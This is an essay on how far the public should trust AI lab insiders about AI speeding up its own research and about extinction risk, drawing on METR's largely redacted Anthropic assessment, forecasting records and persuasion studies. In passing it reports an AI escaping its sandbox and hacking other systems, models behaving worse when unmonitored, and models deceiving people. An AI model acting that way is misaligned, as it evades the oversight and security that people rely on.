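METR's evaluators didn't work for Anthropic, and METR took no payment, but from 12 August to 29 October they saw much of what Anthropic's employees see. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on computing power and forecasts for a future model. The evaluators also interviewed about fifteen employees.

In the main published result, Anthropic's best scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that, according to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가*. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would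 not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR gave the company a full report of about 100 pages, and the public got a shorter version. Park notes that METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgment more than is desirable.

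For the public, then, the assessment is another piece of testimony, although METR is a better witness than most. It had no shares to sell, and its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That surprise makes it less likely that they talked themselves into the finding. But METR depended on Anthropic, which turned down a few of its requests and, partway through, dropped a planned check on how it allocates computing power. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance.

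METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain even after seeing it. Outsiders who imagine that the redacted material contains proof are probably overestimating it.

### What outsiders could work out

Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that one of them, Claude Mythos, was a one-time jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. That argument no longer holds once the scores of unreleased models are included. Those scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, which Anthropic had already published, to about 1.9. An outsider who trusted Anthropic's publications would therefore have been close to METR's estimate before METR gave it.

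The estimate also depends on the method and on which models the analyst includes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are added. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's two explanations for the 1.4, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

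Several people had looked for an acceleration in public data. The research group Epoch AI found that three of four measures had sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the finding doesn't show that AI was speeding up its own development. Revenue is more ambiguous. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total would accelerate as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company was growing faster.

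Anthropic released a figure showing that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR used it to estimate how much more research they were getting done. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, provided that the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagreed. By the autumn, an informed outsider had good reason to suspect an acceleration but couldn't have been as sure of it, or of its cause, as someone with the internal data.

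METR's findings also support what Dario Amodei told the public in September about AI speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz is impatient with anyone who was surprised in November, since those with the secret information "were already shouting from the rooftops". That is a fair point about Amodei, but some insiders also raised the alarm in 2023, when the engineer Cal Newport remembers left OpenAI expecting runaway self-improvement within months. If insiders raise the alarm both when progress is about to take off and when it isn't, listeners can learn little from the alarm alone and need figures like METR's to tell the two cases apart.

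### Data and impressions

Measurements from inside a lab are much better evidence than the impressions of the people who work there. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet they believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved enormously since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still a reason to be cautious about anyone's account of their own productivity.

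Anthropic has published several such accounts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the company's figure and asks what question the employees answered and how long they spent on it. In May, METR (2026) made similar criticisms of a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports. It thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the wording and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

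Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report, found a way to estimate productivity without asking anyone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubled pace of progress. Models get better because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power is growing at its usual rate, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and experiments. If those matter equally and only labor has sped up, then

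speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labor)

so labor must have sped up by a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10, because the easiest discoveries go first and researchers have to keep getting faster just to hold the new pace.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about 12 times, which Cotra thinks matches surprisingly well. The match gives both numbers some support, but only limited support because neither is solid. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 instead of 2, the same reasoning would give a far smaller speed-up in labor, and the employees would seem to have badly overestimated theirs.

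### Which claims access helps with

Employees have the greatest advantage over outsiders in knowing what an unreleased model can do. If Anthropic staff say that an unreleased model can find a certain kind of software flaw, hardly anyone outside the company can contradict them. That advantage ends when the model, or a competitor's equivalent, comes out. Employees also see what happens when AI runs on a huge scale. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as ordinary users do, so they can get more out of the same model.

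For next year's models, access helps less but still a good deal. Employees know which methods worked in small experiments and how much computing power the company is about to use, while outsiders have to guess at most of this. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica. But insiders are often surprised. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*, that they never wanted to be in a situation again "where we underestimate the AI".

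Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is a different sort of question, because nobody has one to examine. Some private evidence is relevant. For example, a lab's employees may know that its models behave worse when their inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring them, or that a promising method of alignment has failed. But to conclude from such evidence that humans would go extinct, an employee also has to argue for claims that can't be established by examining the unreleased models. These are that the problem will persist or grow in systems far more capable than any in existence, that nobody will fix it in time, and that the systems would then be able to kill everyone and would do it.

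METR's conclusions follow this pattern. With more access than any previous outsider, it estimated how fast models were improving. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold for acceleration. Hubinger also considers the risk from current models low. His estimate of more than 10% depends on what he expects from later systems, so colleagues who have seen the same test results could reasonably give a very different number.

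### Who joins a lab

People don't end up at frontier labs by accident, and those who already took superintelligence seriously had more reason to apply. An example shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose that among everyone qualified to work at a lab, 20% would believe that superintelligence is likely to be catastrophic if that were true, and 10% would believe it if it were false. The belief of one such person, picked at random, has a likelihood ratio of 2. Now suppose that believers are ten times as likely as anyone else to join a lab, and that nobody changes their mind after joining. The share of believers inside is then:

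If the claim is true: (10 × 0.2) / (10 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 2/2.8, or about 71%

If the claim is false: (10 × 0.1) / (10 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1/1.9, or about 53%

A believer picked at random from inside the lab provides a likelihood ratio of 0.71/0.53, or about 1.36. A listener who started at 5% would move to 6.7% instead of 9.5%. Most of the staff would believe the claim whether or not it were true, so a visitor would learn little from how many of them are afraid.

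The same selection makes doubters inside the lab more informative. A doubter chosen at random from the qualified population has a ratio of 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, which barely changes the listener's estimate. A doubter inside the lab has a ratio of about 0.29/0.47, or 0.60, which lowers the estimate from 5% to 3.1%. If half a dozen senior researchers at Anthropic announced that they thought extinction was a silly worry, that should reassure people more than the same announcement from half a dozen professors.

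We can't correct for selection by counting believers unless we know how strong the selection was. If the claim were false but believers were about 22 times as likely as others to join, rather than ten times, they would again make up 71% of the staff. Nobody has measured the real factor, though it has probably fallen as the labs have grown. Selection also works in the other direction, since some people are too frightened of AI to help build it, and others, like Jacob Coxon, leave.

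All this affects the beliefs people bring to the job much more than what they learn there. That is another reason to give employees' views more weight on the speed of AI research than on the end of the world.

### The case that insiders are sincere and mistaken

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Cal Newport says he thinks the labs' employees inherited their fear, and he warns readers not to "mistake conviction for correctness." He traces the fear to groups that formed in the early 2000s around hyper-rational thinking and the study of existential risks. They asked what would happen *if* someone built an AI too powerful to contain. After ChatGPT came out, he argues, many of them began to ask what would happen *when* someone did, although nobody had explained how to build such a machine. He compares this to lecturing on fences for cloned tyrannosaurs without saying why anyone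 should expect cloned tyrannosaurs.

Newport didn't soften his view after the September posts. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is many technical innovations away, and that the companies avoid this problem by claiming their models will solve it. Conversations with people connected to the labs have convinced him that the belief is sincere. He finds sincere belief more worrying than marketing, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do.

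Nathan Lambert gives a friendlier, more technical account in Interconnects. Lambert suggests that many of these researchers bet on AI before almost anyone else, and that having been right so often makes them too confident about the next step. Lambert expects human bottlenecks and the models' weak intuition and creativity to limit AI's help with research. Self-improvement, in Lambert's view, will be "lossy", meaning that it will happen but yield much less than the labs expect.

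In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that commentators defer to AI's builders, assuming that "surely they know best", and so scarcely ask where the claims came from. He thinks the technology industry spent years cultivating a myth of geniuses whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, so successfully that it now believes the myth itself. Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, argues in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026) that people who blindly believe warnings about AI will miss real risks such as economic and social upheaval.

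None of this shows that the insiders are wrong about extinction. Albergotti's point holds even if they are right. Newport and Ball mostly explain why people at the labs might hold the belief whether or not it is true. But Newport also claims directly that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and Lambert makes a direct claim about the returns from self-improvement.

The best reply to Newport came from a safety researcher who commented on his first essay. The researcher agreed that language models won't lead to superintelligence and that it isn't imminent, but pointed out that other skeptics of language models, such as Yann LeCun, still consider it plausible within 20 years. The researcher put the chance at roughly 50%. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a tyrannosaur, it would be sensible to discuss how to fence it in. So someone can reject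 most of what the labs believe about their own products and still think the danger from superintelligence deserves attention now.

METR found that AI now seems to be speeding up AI research considerably. This is more awkward for Newport, who called self-improvement a "trope", and for Lambert. It falls well short of showing that self-improvement will run away, and METR was less sure that the acceleration extends to messier tasks, where Lambert expects problems. Both wrote their September pieces before METR's assessment appeared.

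Outsiders face social pressures too. As evidence that lab employees are out of touch, Lambert reports that friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly agree that they are, but Lambert is criticizing lab employees for the same kind of agreement among friends. Lambert also champions models that anyone can download, admits to feeling exposed in the current climate, and expects severe restrictions on developing stronger ones if anyone deliberately uses such a model to hack a company. A professor who has told a large readership that superintelligence is a fairy tale would find it embarrassing to change his mind, and so would a lab employee who has publicly predicted it. It is hard to say which group is under more pressure, so anyone who discounts one group's views for this reason should discount the other's too.

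### Forecasts that have come due

If insiders know better, the predictions they made for specific dates should have been more accurate than other people's. The table lists some well-known forecasts that we can now score.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, August 2023 | In two or three years, a model could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Broadly right |
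| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than the smartest human probably by 2025, and within two years | Wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong for the industry; by Amodei's account, true of much of Anthropic later that year |
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will probably bring systems that can find novel insights | Right, at least in mathematics |
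| Ryan Greenblatt, for 2026 | AI will speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 2 times at Anthropic, in METR's estimate |

Amodei's 2025 prediction missed, seemingly because he saw correctly where his own company was going and assumed that everyone else would follow just as quickly. Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the labs, probably erred in the other direction, though METR's range of plausible values reaches down to 1.3. Outsiders who doubted AI have done worse. Newport wrote in the essay about tyrannosaurs, soon after Eliezer Yudkowsky's book came out in September 2025, that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. Within a year, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs.

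A short list of famous predictions can't settle who forecasts better, because people remember bold forecasts and forget dull ones. A fairer test is to ask many people the same questions in advance and score all the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2022 tournament that included specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. When the Institute scored the early questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, and the specialists had given 24.6%. One question was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the specialists at 8.6%, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

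So knowing the field improved these specialists' forecasts but didn't make them accurate. Most of the specialists didn't work at frontier labs, so the result doesn't show how insiders would have done. But it suggests that anyone who dismissed the labs' forecasts in favor of a cautious outside consensus would have been wrong about AI's abilities more often than right.

The tournament is much less useful on extinction. The typical AI specialist in it gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risk. Someone who predicted the mathematics medal deserves some trust about next year's benchmarks, but that success is hardly evidence of whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth.

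More forecasts will soon reach their deadlines. Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI within three years, a period that ends in January 2028, although a single outcome can't show that 50% was wrong. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects that AI in 2027 will only be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

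### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had spent a year and a half arguing that AI models learn too poorly on the job to replace most workers. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

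Patel calls AI's progress in mathematics "a really important update". In 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI won Olympiad gold, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. OpenAI had commercial reasons to publicize that result, but mathematicians can check the proof without knowing what anybody at OpenAI believes.

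Patel relied on more than mathematics. His essay begins with METR's assessment and figures that the companies released about themselves, including Anthropic's count that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. He also wrote much of the essay with help from Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over its own development. But the assessment and figures are mostly measurements rather than opinions, and someone who distrusted all of them could still rely on the proofs.

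Patel gets from mathematics to superintelligence by arguing that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. He reasons that mathematicians want understanding, which a long list of solved problems only partly gives them, while an AI company mainly wants its models to score better, which a computer can measure. Cindy Wu, one of the critics of this step, objected that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study of training methods since 2019 that he had paid for. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did, and that the data had improved mainly through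 filtering and synthesis, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

A reader can follow that exchange and take a side without trusting anyone at a frontier lab. The exchange is about how soon superintelligence might arrive, and Patel's evidence from mathematics doesn't bear on whether superintelligence would kill us.

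## How the appeal works in public debate and policy

Few voters or legislators will read METR's assessment or follow an argument about training methods, but anyone can understand that the people building a technology are afraid of it. This makes the appeal to insiders useful to a speaker, whatever it is worth as evidence. A campaigner's warning that AI might kill everyone sounds like science fiction. If the campaigner adds that Anthropic's head of alignment science puts the chance above 10%, listeners who want to dismiss the warning have to dismiss his judgment too.

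The appeal also shifts the burden of proof. Someone who predicts an unprecedented disaster normally has to make the case for it. But once a company's own staff have predicted the disaster, the audience expects the company to explain, as Axios put it, "Then why are you racing to build it?" The question is fair, but a bad answer doesn't show that the disaster is coming. Critics can also quote a company's predictions against it even if they think the predictions are false.

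### Experiments on persuasion

Speakers are more convincing when they seem to argue against their own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students a newspaper interview in which either a habitual criminal or a respected public official argued for stricter or more lenient courts. The criminal had no success when he argued for leniency, but when he argued for stricter courts he was about as persuasive as the official. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly cites the experiment as evidence that we trust people more when they have nothing to gain.

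In a 1978 experiment, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons an audience may distrust a speaker. It may suspect a *knowledge bias*, meaning that the speaker's background keeps him from seeing the truth, or a *reporting bias*, meaning that he is telling listeners what they want to hear. These are close to doubts about reliability and sincerity, respectively. Students read a political candidate's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The speech was more persuasive when they learned that the candidate had a business background, or that he was addressing the company's supporters, because they then expected him to favor the company and couldn't attribute his attack to that bias.

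These results may help explain why Evan Hubinger's reply to Jacob Coxon caused such a stir. Hubinger still worked for a company that was about to sell shares, so people would have expected him to keep quiet or play down the danger. The results also suggest why the charge that such warnings are marketing is so damaging. To people who think talk of extinction sells AI, Hubinger seems to be serving his own interests, like the criminal asking for leniency.

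Telling people what experts believe changes their estimate of expert agreement more than it changes their own beliefs. In a 2024 experiment with 10,527 participants in 27 countries, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested the message that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing climate change. The message raised participants' estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 68th percentile. It changed their own beliefs about the climate by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, or to about the 54th percentile at most, and didn't directly increase their support for public action.

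AI researchers do not agree about the risk of extinction, and either side of the debate can cite them in support. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which consensus messages increased support for AI that benefits society.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a 2024 survey that showed members of the US public different arguments for AI risk and asked how their estimates of the risk changed. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, which surprised the writer because people constantly use it in public. This is probably because the argument mentioned an expert estimate of about 5%, so someone who started at 20% and trusted the experts should have lowered their estimate. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best, but the effects were small. In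 a sample of about 570, estimates rose by an average of 1.3% when the page had no counterarguments, and more people lowered their estimates than raised them when it did.

The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 moved much further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, and that newcomers to the subject moved most. But these people had chosen to come, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. The survey also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of a persuasive speaker and a sympathetic crowd.

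The research firm Engagious came closest to testing the appeal as campaigners use it. In July and August 2026 it ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial while listening to show how they feel about each part of a message. The first script told focus groups to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI escaped from its sandbox and hacked other systems. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified.

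Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" from the change but gives no figure. It also added a concession that the danger sounds like Hollywood and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, so the incident may not account for the whole effect. Still, it makes sense that the incident would work better than the warnings, since a listener can accept that something happened without trusting Musk's judgment about the future. The tests also ended before the resignation of Coxon, a young researcher who had given up his shares. He might have been more persuasive to conservatives than three chief executives were.

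### The reaction in September 2026

In November 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilization. People avoid thinking about death, they wrote, and struggle to imagine exponential growth. Ten months later Coxon's thread passed 150 million views. Jan Leike's thread on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg, although Leike was far more senior and made much the same complaint. (A view is not a person, still less a person who agrees, so the thread's success doesn't refute Trippenbach and colleagues.)

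Politicians responded within about two days. Axios reported that Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of racing blindly to be first with a "death machine". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch, and Representative Don Beyer hoped that "warnings like these" would persuade his colleagues to regulate AI quickly. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

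Most of these reactions are weak evidence that the testimony changed anyone's mind. Lieu was renewing an existing proposal, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who called senators to a briefing on AI's dangers, had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz's reaction is more notable because he had been one of the most vocal advocates in Washington for beating China in the AI race. He called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed, but almost any rule could count as a guardrail.

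The Trump administration was less receptive. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defense conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop", and attributed the alarm to "fear of data centers, fear of change". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) also reports that he thought the harms could be reduced by the free market and by companies cooperating with each other and the government. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

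Lichtenberg offers two explanations for why this warning spread so much further than earlier ones. The first is that the public had turned against AI companies for other reasons. Polls found that opposition to data centers became a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity rates. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and data centers weren't a political issue. People angry about their power bills were probably more willing to believe the worst of the companies responsible, but their anger isn't evidence about the risk of extinction.

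The second explanation is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade. The more often people hear a claim, the more plausible it seems, so they repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still. Some repeat it because they assume so many others must know something, and some because they want to be seen on the right side. The second motive is unusually strong for politicians two months from an election.

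A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Lichtenberg therefore concludes that the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Hinton or Mrinank Sharma, and by the same reasoning it doesn't make him less credible. But a cascade encourages people to count the same evidence more than once. A listener who hears one researcher's opinion from five people and treats them as five independent witnesses will become far too confident, even though nobody has lied.

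### Judging a company by what it believes

Cal Newport's response to the September posts shows how a developer's belief can matter even if it is false. Newport rejects the fear of superintelligence and thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that developers equip with hacking tools, strip of safety checks and leave to run unsupervised for days. He still condemns Anthropic for building what its own staff say could kill everyone.

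Criminal law uses the same principle when it treats people as reckless for consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Someone who aims a gun at a crowd and pulls the trigger, believing it may be loaded, has done something terrible even if the gun is empty. This kind of argument works only if developers sincerely believe what they say about the risk, but their beliefs don't have to be reliable. The people making the decisions must also hold the belief themselves, so Amodei's estimate matters more than Hubinger's.

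People can disagree about how dangerous AI is and still agree that Anthropic isn't acting on its own warnings. That allowed very different people to sign *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and Thomas Dietterich, who had objected to the "AI-doomer" slant of the expert survey. They would presumably disagree about what should happen next.

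The Center for AI Safety organized the statement and also published the 2023 sentence about extinction that Amodei signed. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the statement made three charges against Anthropic: that it pitches self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning about it, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Readers can check these charges against filings, policies and lobbying records. The signatures add little to that evidence. Three of the signatories have won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, but they probably know no more about Anthropic's lobbying than other people who follow the news.

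Anthropic argues that the risk is justifiable because stopping would be worse. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or place the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. He wrote that Anthropic had therefore sought a middle way by trying to succeed commercially and push rivals to compete on safety.

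This defense depends on whether the company's participation raises or lowers the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't show. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the company stays in the race and 12% if it drops out, because less careful companies would take its place. By their own estimates, they should stay. But if Anthropic's presence makes everyone else hurry, so that dropping out would reduce the chance to 8%, they should leave. The leaders would tell a reporter "10%" in both cases, so critics can't condemn them on that figure alone. But the leaders will find it much more comfortable, and far more profitable, to believe that staying lowers the risk, which is a good reason to want someone else to check that belief.

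In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building such a technology because they think they can do it more safely than the competition must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to. Soares doesn't claim to know whether building it for that reason is moral. Whether a company tries to change those circumstances seems a better test than whether it stops building. Calling publicly for a slowdown would count in its favor, and lobbying against rules that bind every company would count against it.

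Newport proposes that the companies stop working on their most dangerous agents, which he thinks would barely affect their projected revenue. If that were true, the race would be a very poor excuse for continuing. But Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's filing to mean that having AI improve AI is central to its business plan, and agents that work for days without supervision are presumably a large part of that. Stopping would probably cost Anthropic a lot of revenue, although a company can't justify a risk to everyone else with its own revenue.

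### One fear and several policies

Amodei told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon, but Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei proposed slowing down without halting. Under Amodei's three-step plan, each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

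Amodei argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the risk. He argues against halting because it might give authoritarian governments an advantage and because people would lose the benefits of AI. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

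Amodei and Coxon could agree on a 25% probability of extinction and still disagree about what researchers would do with the extra time, or whether China would slow down too, because neither question depends much on that probability. Someone who cites their shared fear in support of a ban therefore has to argue for the ban separately.

People can also agree about the danger and still disagree about who should decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, and agrees that commercial competition makes AI's risks worse. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning that competition, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

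Many AI policies can win support from people who don't fear catastrophe. In the first round of the Engagious tests, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a kill switch. A legislator can argue for incident reporting by citing incidents that have already happened. The appeal to insiders matters more for a proposal such as a ban on superintelligence, which would be hard to justify by present harms alone. To accept the case for a ban, a listener has to rely on what insiders believe about extinction, and their testimony is weakest on that subject.

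### Mistakes by people who cite insiders

The most common mistake is to overstate the testimony. Newport quoted Hubinger and Samuel Marks accurately, but under the headline "Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People". Hubinger was describing a fear, not stating an intention. Newport also wrote that the company's representatives had "declared that they have no interest in stopping". That claim appears in neither of the posts he quoted, and Marks had written elsewhere that many staff desperately wanted to slow down. Murphy's phrase "death machine" is a similar overstatement, because it implies that a possible accident is the product's purpose.

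A single verb can have the same effect. In February 2024, Axios wrote of a technology that "its own creators admit" could wipe out our species. People can admit only what is true, so "admit" assumes that the creators are right, while "say" or "believe" would have left the question open. The column also counted the AI scholar Fei-Fei Li among the creators, though the "catastrophic risks to society" she described were misinformation, disruption to jobs, bias and invasions of privacy.

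People who cite Amodei often quote only half of his forecast. The 2024 column included both the danger and the promise, but in September 2026 Axios reported only his 25% chance that things go very badly. His own statements also differ enough that people can choose the one that suits them. That month, Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. According to So8res, the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Amodei may think 25% isn't all that high, or he may have had a smaller number in mind. Anyone who quotes one of these remarks should mention the other.

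A listener can still have good reasons to trust Amodei's warnings more than his optimism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential and asserts, without argument, that things can turn out well. We would also expect someone selling a product to be optimistic about it. But Amodei hasn't published a calculation behind his 25% figure either, so a listener who rejects his optimism because he only asserts it should reject the figure for the same reason.

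Some critics rely on statements from people they consider dishonest. This is reasonable when they are judging an AI company, just as a court will admit a party's own statements against it without deciding whether they are believable. It is harder to defend when they want to show that AI is dangerous. *The MisAnthropic Statement* begins with Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI, then accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors. It is fair to use the warning this way, to show hypocrisy. But a reader who also took the warning as confirmation of the danger would be trusting the company on a subject where the statement calls it misleading. That reader would need another reason to believe the warning, such as METR's measurements.

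### Mistakes by people who dismiss them

People who dismiss the warnings often explain why someone would give them without addressing whether they are true. Trump's remark about a hoax designed to help China and David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", which ABC News also reports, are accusations about motive, and AI could be dangerous even if both were accurate. Michael's "fear of change" is a slightly different error because it explains why people share an alarming post, not whether the post is right. Anyone who dismisses Amodei because he sells AI should, by the same standard, dismiss Michael, who had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic in a dispute that was still before the courts.

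According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a disastrous gaffe or calculated fear marketing. A gaffe would have hurt Anthropic and marketing would have helped it, which suggests that people were not sure where the company's interest lay. Neither explanation is evidence of whether he was right about the danger.

It is also a mistake to treat everything a company says as proof of its dishonesty. Critics called Anthropic's warnings hype in September. In the autumn other critics, including Mowshowitz, said its filing played the danger down. Different people made these complaints, so nobody was necessarily inconsistent, and a company can exaggerate to one audience and reassure another. But a reader who would take either kind of statement as evidence of dishonesty is breaking a rule of probability. Let D be the claim that the company is dishonest, and suppose that it will either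 warn (W) or reassure (R). Then:

P(D) = P(D | W) × P(W) + P(D | R) × P(R)

The reader's present suspicion has to be the average of the suspicions they would have after each possible statement, weighted by how likely each statement is. Suppose the reader's suspicion is 50%, and they think there is a 60% chance that the company will warn and a 40% chance that it will reassure. If a warning would raise their suspicion to 60%, a reassurance has to lower it to 35%, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.5. If either statement would raise their suspicion, it was already above 50%, and the company's statements only confirm what the reader had already decided.

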